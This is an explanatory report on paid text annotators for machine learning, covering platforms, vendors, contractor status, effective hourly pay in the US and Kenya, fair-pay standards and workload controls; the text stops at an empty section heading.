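# Working conditions of paid annotators who label text for machine learning

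## How text labelling is bought and who does it

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to raw material so that a machine-learning system can learn from them or developers can test the system against them. A paid text annotator reads a sentence, a forum post or a chatbot's answer and records, for example, its topic, tone or quality, or whether it breaks a rule. Some annotators also write the text themselves. The wider term "data worker" also covers content moderators, who decide which posts stay up on a website. The vocabulary is unsettled, and *Discipline and Label* (2024), a social theory of the trade, lists raters, crowdworkers, microworkers and online freelancers as names for much the same people.

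Large language models learn most of their language from raw, unlabelled text. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, paid human work comes afterwards, when developers adjust the model using first examples of good answers and then people's rankings of its output.

### One job from start to finish

A company that orders labels, for example to sort 10,000 forum posts into toxic and harmless ones, is called the requester. Its staff first write guidelines that define each label and settle awkward cases, such as whether a swear word counts as toxic when it has no target, or a slur when it appears in a quotation. They also decide how many people will label each post, how much an annotator earns per post, and who may take part.

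Entry conditions can be strict. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers used Prolific, a platform for surveys and labelling, to recruit people to sort quotations about COVID vaccination by theme. They admitted only people in the United States or the United Kingdom who spoke English as a first language, had at least some college education and held an approval rating of at least 95 percent, meaning that earlier requesters had accepted nearly all their work. As test questions, they used four quotations on which previous annotators had strongly agreed. They set the price by estimating how long the task would take and aiming for $12 an hour, and paid more if the estimate turned out too short. Not all requesters make up the difference, so an annotator on a piece rate, a fixed payment per item or task, can be underpaid when the requester underestimates the time.

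*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a job in which 30 people from Prolific each took 200 sentences and marked which aspects of a product or service each sentence praised or criticised. Two of them, who supplied 400 of the 6,000 sets of labels, misread the guidelines and gave a sentiment to every aspect category.

Requesters look for such errors by planting items whose answers they already know, comparing annotators with one another, or rereading a sample. They then accept or reject the work. According to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, the platform usually transfers the money once the requester approves the work, and keeps a fee from the requester, the annotator or both. A rejection usually means no pay. It also lowers the annotator's approval rating, and an annotator whose rating falls below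 95 percent no longer qualifies for jobs like the vaccination one.

Last, the requester combines the labels. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If each annotator is right four times in five and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of five about 94 percent. The gain disappears if all the annotators misread the guidelines in the same way. Collecting three labels on each of 10,000 posts also means paying for 30,000 judgements. For harder material, requesters can use adjudication. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used it to record how research papers on language processing describe their annotators. Two people labelled each case independently and discussed their differences, and a third decided where they could not agree. The annotators were professors, researchers and students, and the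 staff time for 41 papers cost roughly €6,300.

### Three text tasks, with a sample item each

| Task | Invented sample item | What the annotator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a post as toxic | "People like you are why this town is dying. Do us all a favour and move." | One label from a fixed list: toxic or not toxic |
| Ranking two chatbot answers | Question: how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? Answer A: a few days, if it went in soon after cooking. Answer B: several weeks, just smell it first. | A is better than B, sometimes with a note on how much better |
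| Writing a model answer | A request to explain to a tenant, in plain words, what a notice period is | Several paragraphs of finished text, sometimes with a list of criteria for marking other answers |

The first task takes seconds. The second produces a preference label, a record of which answer the annotator judged better. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how one developer, Anthropic, recruited annotators for this work. In 2022 its researchers mainly hired Americans with Amazon Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and kept those who did the most work, without filtering them on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They later added workers from the freelance site Upwork. By the time of its Claude 3 model in 2024, Anthropic had several data work companies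 hire and manage the annotators.

Some annotation work involves writing text, which is slower. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese translation by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a project at Mercor, a start-up that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other annotators then reviewed the result. Managers called the buyer only "the client". The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

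### Platforms and vendors

Katya's client reached her through a platform, a website that passes tasks to workers. These workers are usually independent contractors who work at home on their own computers. On an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, requesters posted tasks of any kind with a price, and workers picked from the list. Newer platforms such as Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, specialise in AI work and match people to projects.

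The other way to buy labels is from a vendor, an outsourcing firm that hires or contracts annotators. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is an ethnography of an Indian vendor, given the pseudonym Data Futures. The firm's head office in Bangalore won projects and passed them to six annotation centres in smaller cities and towns. The entry-level annotators at these centres were mostly recent bachelor's or master's graduates in their twenties. More senior colleagues checked their work in two roles, quality check and quality assurance.

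The two routes are hard to tell apart in practice. The World Bank lists Appen, an Australian company, among its examples of microwork platforms. Silva's 2026 study, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts it as an outsourcing firm. Silva wrote the study for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, and drew on press reports, union statements and company publications. The study identifies at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with data work. Amazon alone appears to use 18. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour takes place elsewhere.

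An annotator at the end of such a chain works to terms that somebody else agreed. The clearest example is the labelling guidelines. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) observed firms that labelled images, where clients decided what the labels meant and some clients hired outside consultants to grade the firm's performance. Annotators mostly did not resent this, because they thought the client knew what the product needed. Pressure on price and speed also reached annotators through the chain, as the firms competed on both and organised the work to be fast and uniform.

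Contract changes do more harm. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the big technology companies spread their orders over many suppliers and can move them. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, about a year after American annotators on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google had supplied around 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has published how many contractors lost work. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, a rival of Meta, quickly said it would leave, and other clients followed. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

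SOMO campaigns on these issues, and the companies dispute its interpretation. Google cited efficiency as its reason for leaving Appen, and the timing of the raise does not prove otherwise. Scale told SOMO that nothing connects Meta's investment with how much contributors earned or how much work they could get. However, the job losses are documented, and they followed decisions by clients that had no contract with the annotators. Clients also seem to ask little about labour conditions. Amazon screens the vendors it recommends on its cloud marketplace for security and non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks their working conditions.

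### Employees and independent contractors

An employee works under an employer's direction for a wage. An independent contractor is legally a small business that sells a service, decides when and how to do the work, and bears its own costs and risks. Details differ between countries, but usually only employees are legally entitled to the minimum wage, overtime pay, paid holiday and sick leave, employer contributions to pensions and social insurance, compensation for injury at work, and protection against unfair dismissal. Contractors also often lack a secure right to bargain collectively.

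Much therefore depends on who controls the work in practice. Scale told SOMO that contributors on its Remotasks platform "choose when and how much they work". Combs's *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* (December 2025) describes a class action alleging that Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, deliberately misclassified employees as contractors. The annotators' law firm says that Surge demanded unpaid training, which is hard to reconcile with running one's own business. Scale has settled similar claims in California, according to press reports. Katya's terms at Mercor included a background check and monitoring software on her laptop.

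Some annotators are not even classed as contractors. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia and found that companies classed them as "users" and gave them a user agreement instead of a contract. Annotators employed by vendors have somewhat better terms. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study mostly of firms that label data for self-driving cars, found that staff received pensions and insurance, which platforms do not offer, but were anxious and had almost no path to promotion.

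### How many annotators there are, and where

Nobody has counted the world's annotators, largely because the companies that have the numbers don't publish them. The largest published figure is the World Bank's estimate of 156.4 million "microworkers", people who do small digital tasks online. For its report on online gig work, the Bank's researchers ran a web survey in 17 countries in 2022 and used internet-traffic data to extend the results to the rest of the world. The figure is a poor guide to the number of annotators because it includes people who solve captchas, answer surveys and like posts for money. It also rests on an estimate of 435 million online gig workers of every kind, the top of a range that starts at 154 million in the World Bank's own overview. That lower figure, produced by a different method, is smaller than the estimate for microworkers alone. The sociologist Antonio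 Casilli questioned the 435 million estimate, which he called staggering, in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023).

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that the US industry provided about 200,000 "earning opportunities" and 9,000 full-time jobs in 2024. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) states that Scale commissioned the study. Each earning opportunity is one person, whether they worked all year or for one weekend. The study derives the number from Scale's own data and an estimate of the American market, which it could narrow only to between $2.7 billion and $5 billion. If headcount is proportional to revenue, the same method would give a range of about 140,000 to 260,000 people. The figure covers work on images, audio and sensor data as well as text.

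Companies' own worker counts also need to be read with care. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers, but that figure counted registrations. Research from 2018 put the number working at any one time closer to 2,000. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, a figure that counts people who are working.

Evidence on where annotators live is also patchy. The World Bank found that on one large microwork platform, the share of workers from low- and middle-income countries rose from half in 2009 to 84 percent in 2023. The growth was driven by South Asia, and few workers came from sub-Saharan Africa. Privacy International reports that AI companies' labelling has spread to Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. Mechanical Turk was an exception, as most of its workers were in the United States.

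### From crowds to professionals

Language models now do much of the simple labelling that requesters used to buy from crowds. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes reserving scarce experts for the difficult cases and having the models revise the labelling guidelines based on the experts' feedback.

AI companies now also pay professionals to write down what good work looks like in fields such as finance and advertising. Models could learn coding by trial and error because a program can be run to see whether it works, but a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested this way. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms like Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers, at advertised rates far above any in crowd work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the recruits as professionals between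 jobs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job and a side gig, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

Many annotators already had degrees when their tasks did not require them, but some requesters now pay for the training behind the degree. Of the 914 annotators whom Oxford Economics surveyed on Outlier, 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, as did around two-thirds of the World Bank's microworkers, whose tasks did not require one. But most of Yang's ten interviewees still did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, because specialised tasks were rare and hard to get. All ten said that work was getting scarcer.

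### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. It had stopped taking new customers in July and announced the closure on 25 August, giving no reason beyond an "assessment". Kauffman had worked on the platform full-time and later organised its workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she writes that only a fraction of users saw the closure banner and that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon's email came two days later. Another organiser said in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) that the platform had been declining for years as workers moved to competitors.

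Much of what scholars know about annotators' pay and fatigue comes from Mechanical Turk, so its closure matters to anyone who reads the research. Its workers did short tasks, often for a few cents, mostly from American homes, and could stop whenever they liked. A graduate working a shift at a vendor's office in an Indian town cannot stop at will, and a lawyer who spends three hours on one model answer is doing a different job. Results from Mechanical Turk therefore apply best to short, simple items on open platforms. Even for those tasks, recent results may not reflect human fatigue, because academics in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46 percent of the platform's workers were using AI models to complete their tasks.

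## What annotators earn per hour

An annotator on a piece rate has no hourly wage. Anyone who wants to compare the pay with a wage has to divide the money by the time, and the answer depends a good deal on which hours go into the division. Effective hourly pay counts all of them:

effective hourly pay = (items × piece rate × share accepted) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Paid hours are the time annotators spend on items that have a price. Unpaid hours are the time they spend finding tasks, reading instructions, taking entry tests and waiting. Time spent on items that the requester later rejects counts as paid here, because the share of items accepted already accounts for the lost pay.

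If an item pays $0.30 and takes two minutes, an annotator can complete 30 in an hour. A requester who considers only the price and the task time would therefore calculate hourly pay of $9.00, well above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. If the requester rejects 5 percent of the items, the annotator earns $8.55. If the annotator also spends 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, that $8.55 covers 80 minutes, and effective hourly pay falls to about $6.41.

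Twenty minutes is a realistic figure for unpaid time. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022), a framework for documenting how people labelled a dataset, cites a report that found 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour of crowd work. For annotators to actually earn $9.00 an hour under the conditions of the example, the requester would have to pay 42 cents an item.

### When the time estimate is off

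To set a piece rate, a requester typically times a small trial and multiplies the median time by the hourly target. Even if the trial was accurate, about half the annotators will take longer than the median and earn less than the target. On a two-minute item that pays $0.30, an annotator who takes three minutes makes $6.00 an hour before any deductions, and one who takes 90 seconds makes $12.00.

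Using the mean time helps a little, because a few very slow annotators usually raise it above the median. A requester who wants most annotators to reach the target has to set the price for a slower worker. If three quarters of them finish within three minutes, the price rises to 45 cents and the labels cost 50% more. Alternatively, the requester can pay the lower rate first and then top up the pay of those who took longer.

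*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) describes a Mechanical Turk task in which workers read a 244-word document and marked each mention of two people or things named in it. Kummerfeld expected this to take three minutes and paid 60 cents, aiming for $12 an hour. Four workers reported earning $7.88, $11.25, $12.93 and $14.59 an hour on TurkerView, a site where workers review requesters. The slowest took about four and a half minutes. A second task, rating the sentiment of ten examples, also aimed for $12 an hour but took less time than expected, and three reviewers reported earning between $22 and $51 an hour.

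Seven reviews are too few to estimate average pay reliably, but they show that actual pay can differ widely from a stated target even when the requester is trying to pay properly. The reviews also leave out the unpaid time of the 657 people who opened the marking task and returned it, compared with 216 who completed it.

### What the Mechanical Turk logs recorded

The best measurements of effective hourly pay come from Mechanical Turk, because workers there could install a browser extension that timed their work. These measurements describe past pay, since the platform has closed and the largest set of logs is about ten years old.

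*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The workers had chosen to install an extension that showed the hourly value of tasks. The researchers divided each worker's total earnings by the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or abandoning them, and found a median of $1.77 an hour. Some workers reserved tasks by accepting several at once, which inflated their measured time. Grouping overlapping tasks into sessions to correct for this raised the median to at most $2.11. Only about 4 percent of workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour.

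Abandoned tasks accounted for much of the shortfall. Workers gave up on about one task in eight, and those tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the logs, nearly a third. The logs don't record why workers quit, but plausible reasons include confusing instructions, broken pages and dislike of the task. Short gaps between tasks, which probably include some searching for work, added about 4,600 hours.

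Most requesters paid better than the median of $1.77 an hour suggests. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low payers posted far more work, and one requester posted more than 400,000 tasks. Pay also varied by type of task, with transcribing data or images bringing a little over $1 an hour. A group of judgement tasks that included rating articles and sorting web pages had a median of $8.94, though two thirds of that group concerned videos. The $1.77 median is therefore not the going rate for labelling text. It also combines workers from different countries, a limitation that Hara, Milland and colleagues (2019) set out to address in *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk*. In a letter described by UCLA Anderson Review, legislators still used the figure to illustrate the conditions of AI data workers.

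For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) paid 100 Mechanical Turk workers $10 each to run a browser extension for a week while working as usual. The extension recorded which page of the site a worker was using and whether the worker was active there. This separated paid tasks from unpaid work such as searching for tasks, messaging requesters and checking on payments. Across 40,903 tasks, the median hourly wage was $3.76 for time spent on tasks alone and $2.83 when unpaid work was included.

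On a median day these workers spent 67 minutes on paid tasks and 33 on unpaid work, and the median unpaid share was 33 percent. Counting the unpaid time lowered median hourly pay by a quarter rather than a third. The two figures can differ because they are separate medians, and the worker with the median unpaid share may not be the worker with the median pay.

The largest part of the unpaid work was on tasks that expired before the worker could submit them. Unpaid work made up about 20 percent of the total for workers with Amazon's "master" qualification and about 43 percent for everyone else, but the gap is only suggestive because just 21 of the 100 workers were masters. If anything, $2.83 an hour is too high, since the researchers left the time spent reading instructions out of both the paid and the unpaid hours.

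### Rejections and entry tests

Rejected work takes up little of workers' time on average. Requesters rejected 0.6 percent of the tasks with a known outcome in Hara and colleagues' logs, but Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 percent of crowd workers had experienced rejected or unpaid work. These figures are compatible because, if each task has a 0.6 percent risk of rejection, a worker who submits 500 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of at least one rejection.

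A few requesters also reject far more work than the average. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) examined the language and speech tasks available to a new Mechanical Turk worker during one week in August 2021. Workers had reported rejections by only 10 of the 72 requesters with reviews, but four of those 10 had rejected more than a quarter of the work. Some requesters reject whole batches when the results disappoint them, even if their own instructions were at fault. Of the 56 tasks whose content the researchers could inspect, 12 had incomplete instructions. Workers had also reviewed the pay on 54 tasks from that week, and 24 of these paid less than $7.25 an hour.

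Workers can usually bear losing 60 cents to a rejection, but the damage to their approval rating is worse, and they may abandon a task they think might be rejected to avoid it. Their lost time would then count toward the total for abandoned tasks, which is much larger than the total for rejections. Díaz and colleagues add that on some platforms the requester keeps full rights over rejected work, and so can refuse payment and still use the labels.

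Unpaid entry tests reduce hourly earnings more when the job is short. A one-hour test adds six minutes of unpaid work to each paid hour of a ten-hour project, and thirty minutes if the project lasts only two hours. Someone who fails the test, or passes but never receives a task, is paid nothing for that time. Kummerfeld raises this objection to the common practice of admitting people to a task only after they answer screening questions correctly.

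Kummerfeld's main concern is badly paid work that people do to qualify for better work. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk accepted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks. Kummerfeld estimated from Reddit posts that workers took a median of 2.25 months to reach this number, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. They spent most of that time on tasks that experienced workers had passed over. The estimate is based on a handful of people who chose to post about their progress. The requirement meant that a requester could pay a fair rate and still depend on other requesters' badly paid tasks to select workers.

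### The CloudResearch figures

In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) describe the same platform much more favorably. From more than 26 million task records, they calculated a mean wage of $6.85 an hour at the end of 2019, up from $5.48 in the second half of 2015. They also surveyed 4,094 American workers in two rounds. Ninety percent were satisfied with the amount of stress in the work. On average, respondents said about 85 percent of requesters treated them honestly and fairly, compared with 74 percent of employers elsewhere.

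All the authors are affiliated with CloudResearch, which sells researchers access to online participants, including those on Mechanical Turk. They disclosed this and published their data and materials. The firm had an obvious interest in the answer, but its database let the researchers draw a random sample from a list of active workers, which no earlier survey could do. Their findings on attitudes are better evidence about the typical American user than interviews with people who volunteered to talk.

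The wage figure needs more care. It counts only the time between the start and end of a task, so it leaves out searching. The records also come from studies that researchers ran through CloudResearch, and these are unlikely to include much of the bulk transcription that paid so little. Moss and colleagues call the $2 estimate by Hara and colleagues an outlier. Much of the difference, though, comes from the choice of average, as Hara and colleagues' own logs show:

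| Unit | Median hourly pay | Mean hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker counts once | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Each task counts once | $2.54 | $5.66 |

A mean over tasks gives $5.66 an hour, close to what Moss and colleagues found for late 2015. They defend the mean with the example of a worker who does nine tasks for $1 and one for $20. The worker has earned an average of $2.90 a task, and the median of $1 would leave out most of that income. This holds for one worker, but across the platform a small group did many of the well-paid tasks, and a mean over tasks averages their earnings with everyone else's. A median over workers counts beginners and casual users as much as regular workers, and half the people in the logs had recorded about six hours of work or less. Neither average is quite right for someone deciding whether the platform could pay the rent.

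In the same surveys that measured satisfaction, 65 percent of workers said they were underpaid, compared with 43 percent of Americans in general. More than half called the work a form of paid leisure, which helps explain how people could feel both underpaid and unstressed. About a fifth used the money for essential expenses. Similarly, a Pew Research Center survey cited in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* found that a quarter of workers drew all or most of their income from the platform. Low pay is a serious problem for workers who depend on the money, even if most are content.

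### Pay in the United States in 2025

The main source on current American pay is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran from April to July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance may well have been more likely to answer, so the percentages describe the respondents and not all American annotators.

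The median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 usable answers, and the median week had 29 paid hours, which works out to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees, the largest group, reported $14.60 an hour, and full-time employees reported $21. Independent contractors reported $20.50, but only 21 of them gave a figure. Contractors also pay their own expenses, so their rate is not directly comparable with an employee's.

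These stated wages cover only paid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting would lower effective hourly pay from $15 to about $13.60, and eight would lower it to about $11.75. More than half also said they were not paid for time spent on qualifying tests, and 56 percent of contractors said the same of training.

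The survey asked whether respondents had ever calculated their effective hourly pay. Of the 22 who had, 16 (73 percent) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. This group is small, and people who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to do the calculation, so the result does not show that three quarters of American data workers earn less than the minimum wage.

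Some annotators with hourly contracts are in effect paid by the task, and can lose pay when the work takes longer than estimated. A worker at the vendor Telus described a five-minute allowance for reviewing videos. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five, which halved their hourly rate. On the platform Outlier, a former worker had two hours to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving before the task expired, and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

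The $15 figure is much higher than the Mechanical Turk figures, but the gap reflects differences in the kind of job and the method as well as the passing of a decade. Hara and colleagues timed workers from several countries on all sorts of small tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked Americans, most of them employees of vendors, for their hourly wage.

### Pay in Kenya in 2026

Evidence from lower-wage countries is more limited. *Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) gives preliminary results from 57 responses to a survey in Kenya by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association, a workers' organisation. The association recruited respondents through its own channels, shortly after more than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs because Meta had ended its contract with the vendor Sama.

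In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or vendor, and men 26,107 (about $200). WageIndicator did not adjust these averages for working hours, so the gap may not mean that men received more for the same work. If respondents worked 45 hours a week, the average WageIndicator mentions, pay would come to roughly $0.85 to $1.05 an hour. This estimate is rough because many worked for several platforms and some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

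WageIndicator adjusted for hours when it compared pay with legal minimums for similar jobs. Ninety-four percent of the women and 72 percent of the men reached the minimum. Two in ten men and no women reached the Living Tariff, WageIndicator's estimate of what a self-employed person must charge to cover living costs and the costs of the work. With only 57 respondents, each of these shares could change considerably in a larger sample, but the gap between the shares meeting the two standards is too wide to be an accident of sampling.

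### Advertised rates for experts

The highest figures in press coverage are advertised rates for professionals, such as the $400 an hour for lawyers that PYMNTS reported in 2026. These rates are for each hour of accepted work, so an expert's earnings also depend on how many such hours they get and how much unpaid time they put in first.

The Pulitzer Center collected job postings by Mindrift, a platform that recruits people for their expertise, between March and July 2025. Many of the postings did not say that work was not guaranteed. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, and many of its workers told the reporters that they had no tasks for weeks or even months after joining. One saw the same few people picking up most of the work.

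Suppose a biologist accepts an advertised $100 an hour, spends three unpaid hours on tests and onboarding, and then receives five hours of tasks. Effective hourly pay is $62.50, still a good wage, but if no more work arrives that month, the income is only $500. Monthly income would therefore be more useful to an expert than hourly pay, which is a poor measure of such a job because it leaves out days without tasks unless the annotator has to spend them waiting for work.

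Qualifications do not guarantee a high rate either. A respondent with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited biology experts but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Another respondent said that the pay stayed the same whatever people did. These accounts don't show that the advertised rates are false, and some lawyers and doctors surely receive them. But a claim that annotation now pays hundreds of dollars an hour needs evidence of what annotators earn, which job advertisements don't provide.

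### What counts as fair pay

People most often judge these figures against the legal minimum wage, which is public and precise, and a breach of it has an agreed meaning. According to AFP, Scale AI says its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. But minimum wage law usually doesn't apply to contractors, so for them the minimum is only a comparison. Employees' working time also includes waiting at their desks, while annotators' paid minutes may not, so a platform can match the minimum on paid minutes and still leave annotators below it for the day. The minimum may also be too low to live on. The US federal rate is $7.25 an hour, while the state minimum was $13.75 in Missouri, where one respondent to the union survey earned $14 an hour as a search rater.

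A living wage is based on the cost of housing, food and other basics. It is the more important benchmark, but estimates differ because they depend on judgments about what a decent life includes and how many people one wage should support. For contractors, it also has to cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay, as the Living Tariff does.

Comparing annotators' pay with the local average shows how annotation pays relative to other jobs. This comparison suits a case like Kenya's, where most respondents had a bachelor's degree and could reasonably compare themselves with other graduates. But average pay can be low throughout a poor region, so the comparison doesn't show whether annotators earn enough to cover their living costs.

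Some requesters set their own minimum pay, which they can do without waiting for a change in the law. Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?* describes a researcher who discovered how little survey participants were earning and paid bonuses to more than 1,400 of them to raise their pay to $10 an hour. For a three-minute survey of 800 people, raising the payment from 20 cents to 50 cents adds $240. The same increase would be a serious expense for a dataset of millions of labels. A private minimum also depends on the requester's own timing of the task, and Kummerfeld's case shows that a target of $12 an hour can become $7.88.

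These standards can be far apart, as they are in Kenya. The legal minimum for general labourers in the main cities is now 18,047 shillings a month (Lawi, *COTU backs new wage rise as businesses brace for higher labour costs*, 2026), up from 16,114 (WageIndicator, *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026*, 2026). The Standard's *Poor pay, double taxation and falling incomes mask Kenya's growth* puts average earnings per employee at 678,795 shillings in 2025, after inflation, or about 56,600 a month. The dollar amounts below assume a 45-hour week and 130 shillings to the dollar.

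| Monthly amount | Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage, general labourer in the main cities | 18,047 |
| Women in the data-worker survey, main job | 21,850 |
| Men in the data-worker survey, main job | 26,107 |
| Average earnings per employee, 2025 | about 56,600 |
| US federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour | about 184,000 |
| A requester's own minimum of $12 an hour | about 304,000 |

The same wage can therefore be above the legal minimum, less than half the national average, and about a tenth of what an American academic would consider decent. Anyone who calls pay "fair" or "above minimum wage" needs to say which standard they mean and which hours they counted.

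*Are all "research fields" equal?* reports that a sizeable number of people use these platforms to earn or sustain an income, unlike student volunteers in psychology laboratories, who expect expenses and not a wage. *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* makes a similar point about people who work long hours and meet basic needs this way. There is still some doubt about whether a wage standard belongs here at all, because someone who answers a few surveys in front of the television is arguably not at work, and most of Moss and colleagues' respondents saw themselves that way. Since a requester usually can't tell which kind of person will pick up a task, it is sensible to set pay for someone who needs the money. Overpaying a hobbyist does little harm.

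### Do low local prices justify lower pay?

Companies send much data work to countries in the Global South, where, as SOMO notes, wages tend to be lower. There is a reasonable argument for paying less there. Two hundred dollars buys far more in Nairobi than in New York, so equal dollar rates mean unequal living standards. People also judge a job against the other jobs they could get, and an annotator in Kenya earning $12 an hour would make more than five times the national average. At that rate, a requester with a fixed budget would have to buy far fewer labels or take the work elsewhere. Proponents conclude that since people take the low-paid work freely, they must be better off with it than without it.

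Ephantus Kanyugi, vice president of the Data Labelers Association, argues that the costs of the job cancel out much of the advantage of Kenya's lower cost of living. Home-based annotators must pay for insurance, internet access, power and water, and a laptop isn't necessarily cheaper in Nairobi than in New York, even if rent is. He says people who assume that $200 a month is enough in Kenya are thinking of an employee's wage.

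Annotators' choice to take the work shows only that it is better than their alternatives, which may be very poor. Joan Kinyua, the association's president, says younger workers are usually comfortable with low pay because they do not know how much they should be earning. Their consent counts for less when only the company hiring them knows what the work is worth.

A stronger objection is that annotators' pay can be low even by local standards. The Kenyan respondents earned less than half of average pay in Kenya, although most had degrees. The comparison is rough because the survey figures cover only the main job and don't account for hours worked. Still, low local prices cannot explain why annotators earn so much less than other people who face the same prices, or why some American raters on $14 an hour need public assistance.

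One argument for equal pay across countries is that a label made in Nairobi is worth as much to the requester as the same label made in Ohio. On this view, at least part of what requesters save by paying a poor country's wages should go to the people who live there. Surveys can't determine how much, because that is a question about justice, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

Differences in local prices justify paying annotators different dollar amounts in different places, provided that the lower amount still supports a decent life there. They give no reason to leave time unpaid. Waiting for a task takes up an annotator's time wherever they live, and a requester who adjusts the rate for local prices can still count every hour when setting it.

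## Workload, working hours and rest

Requesters and vendors control an annotator's pace mainly through time limits, targets and accuracy scores. Hours depend more on the kind of job. A vendor's employee works the shift a supervisor assigns, while a contractor on a platform chooses when to log in but cannot control when tasks appear.

### How requesters and vendors set the pace

On a platform, each item usually has a timer. If the time runs out, the item goes to someone else and the annotator loses the pay for it. Annotators in a vendor's office are more likely to have a daily target. An annotator who must label 400 posts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. If one difficult post takes three minutes, the annotator has to finish nine others in a minute each to get back on schedule.

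Time limits per task are hard to set for text, because one answer may be ten times as long as another. Raters at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, judged and rewrote answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian in September 2025 that one rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15. Fact-checking is the easiest of these steps to skip, because the rating doesn't show whether the rater looked anything up.

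Accuracy scores, the share of planted or rechecked items that an annotator labeled correctly, discourage this kind of haste, but a score based on a small sample depends heavily on luck. Suppose an annotator labels 95 percent of items correctly, and the vendor checks 20 items a week and issues a warning for any score below 90 percent. Three mistakes are enough for a warning, and the chance of making at least three is about 7.5 percent in any week. Over ten weeks, this annotator is more likely than not to get a warning, even with no change in how carefully they work.

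Employers also track what people do at their computers, as Mercor did with the monitoring software on Katya's laptop. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outsourcing company Teleperformance told a former moderator in Kenya that it had held attendance records, building and system access logs, browsing history and camera footage. Activity tracking is flawed for text work because software that counts keystrokes and mouse movements records careful reading as idleness.

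The moderators in that study felt that their targets conflicted with their scores, because they had to get through large numbers of posts quickly and wrong labels counted against them. Two vendors tied bonuses of up to 20 percent of monthly gross salary to targets that the contracts did not specify. The moderators never saw their evaluation scores, and some got no bonus even though they had met their targets. One worker received a performance rating of zero and a raise of 1,400 shillings in the same annual review.

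An annotator who keeps missing targets can lose pay or their job. A platform seldom has to dismiss anyone, because it can stop offering them tasks or close their account.

### Waiting for tasks

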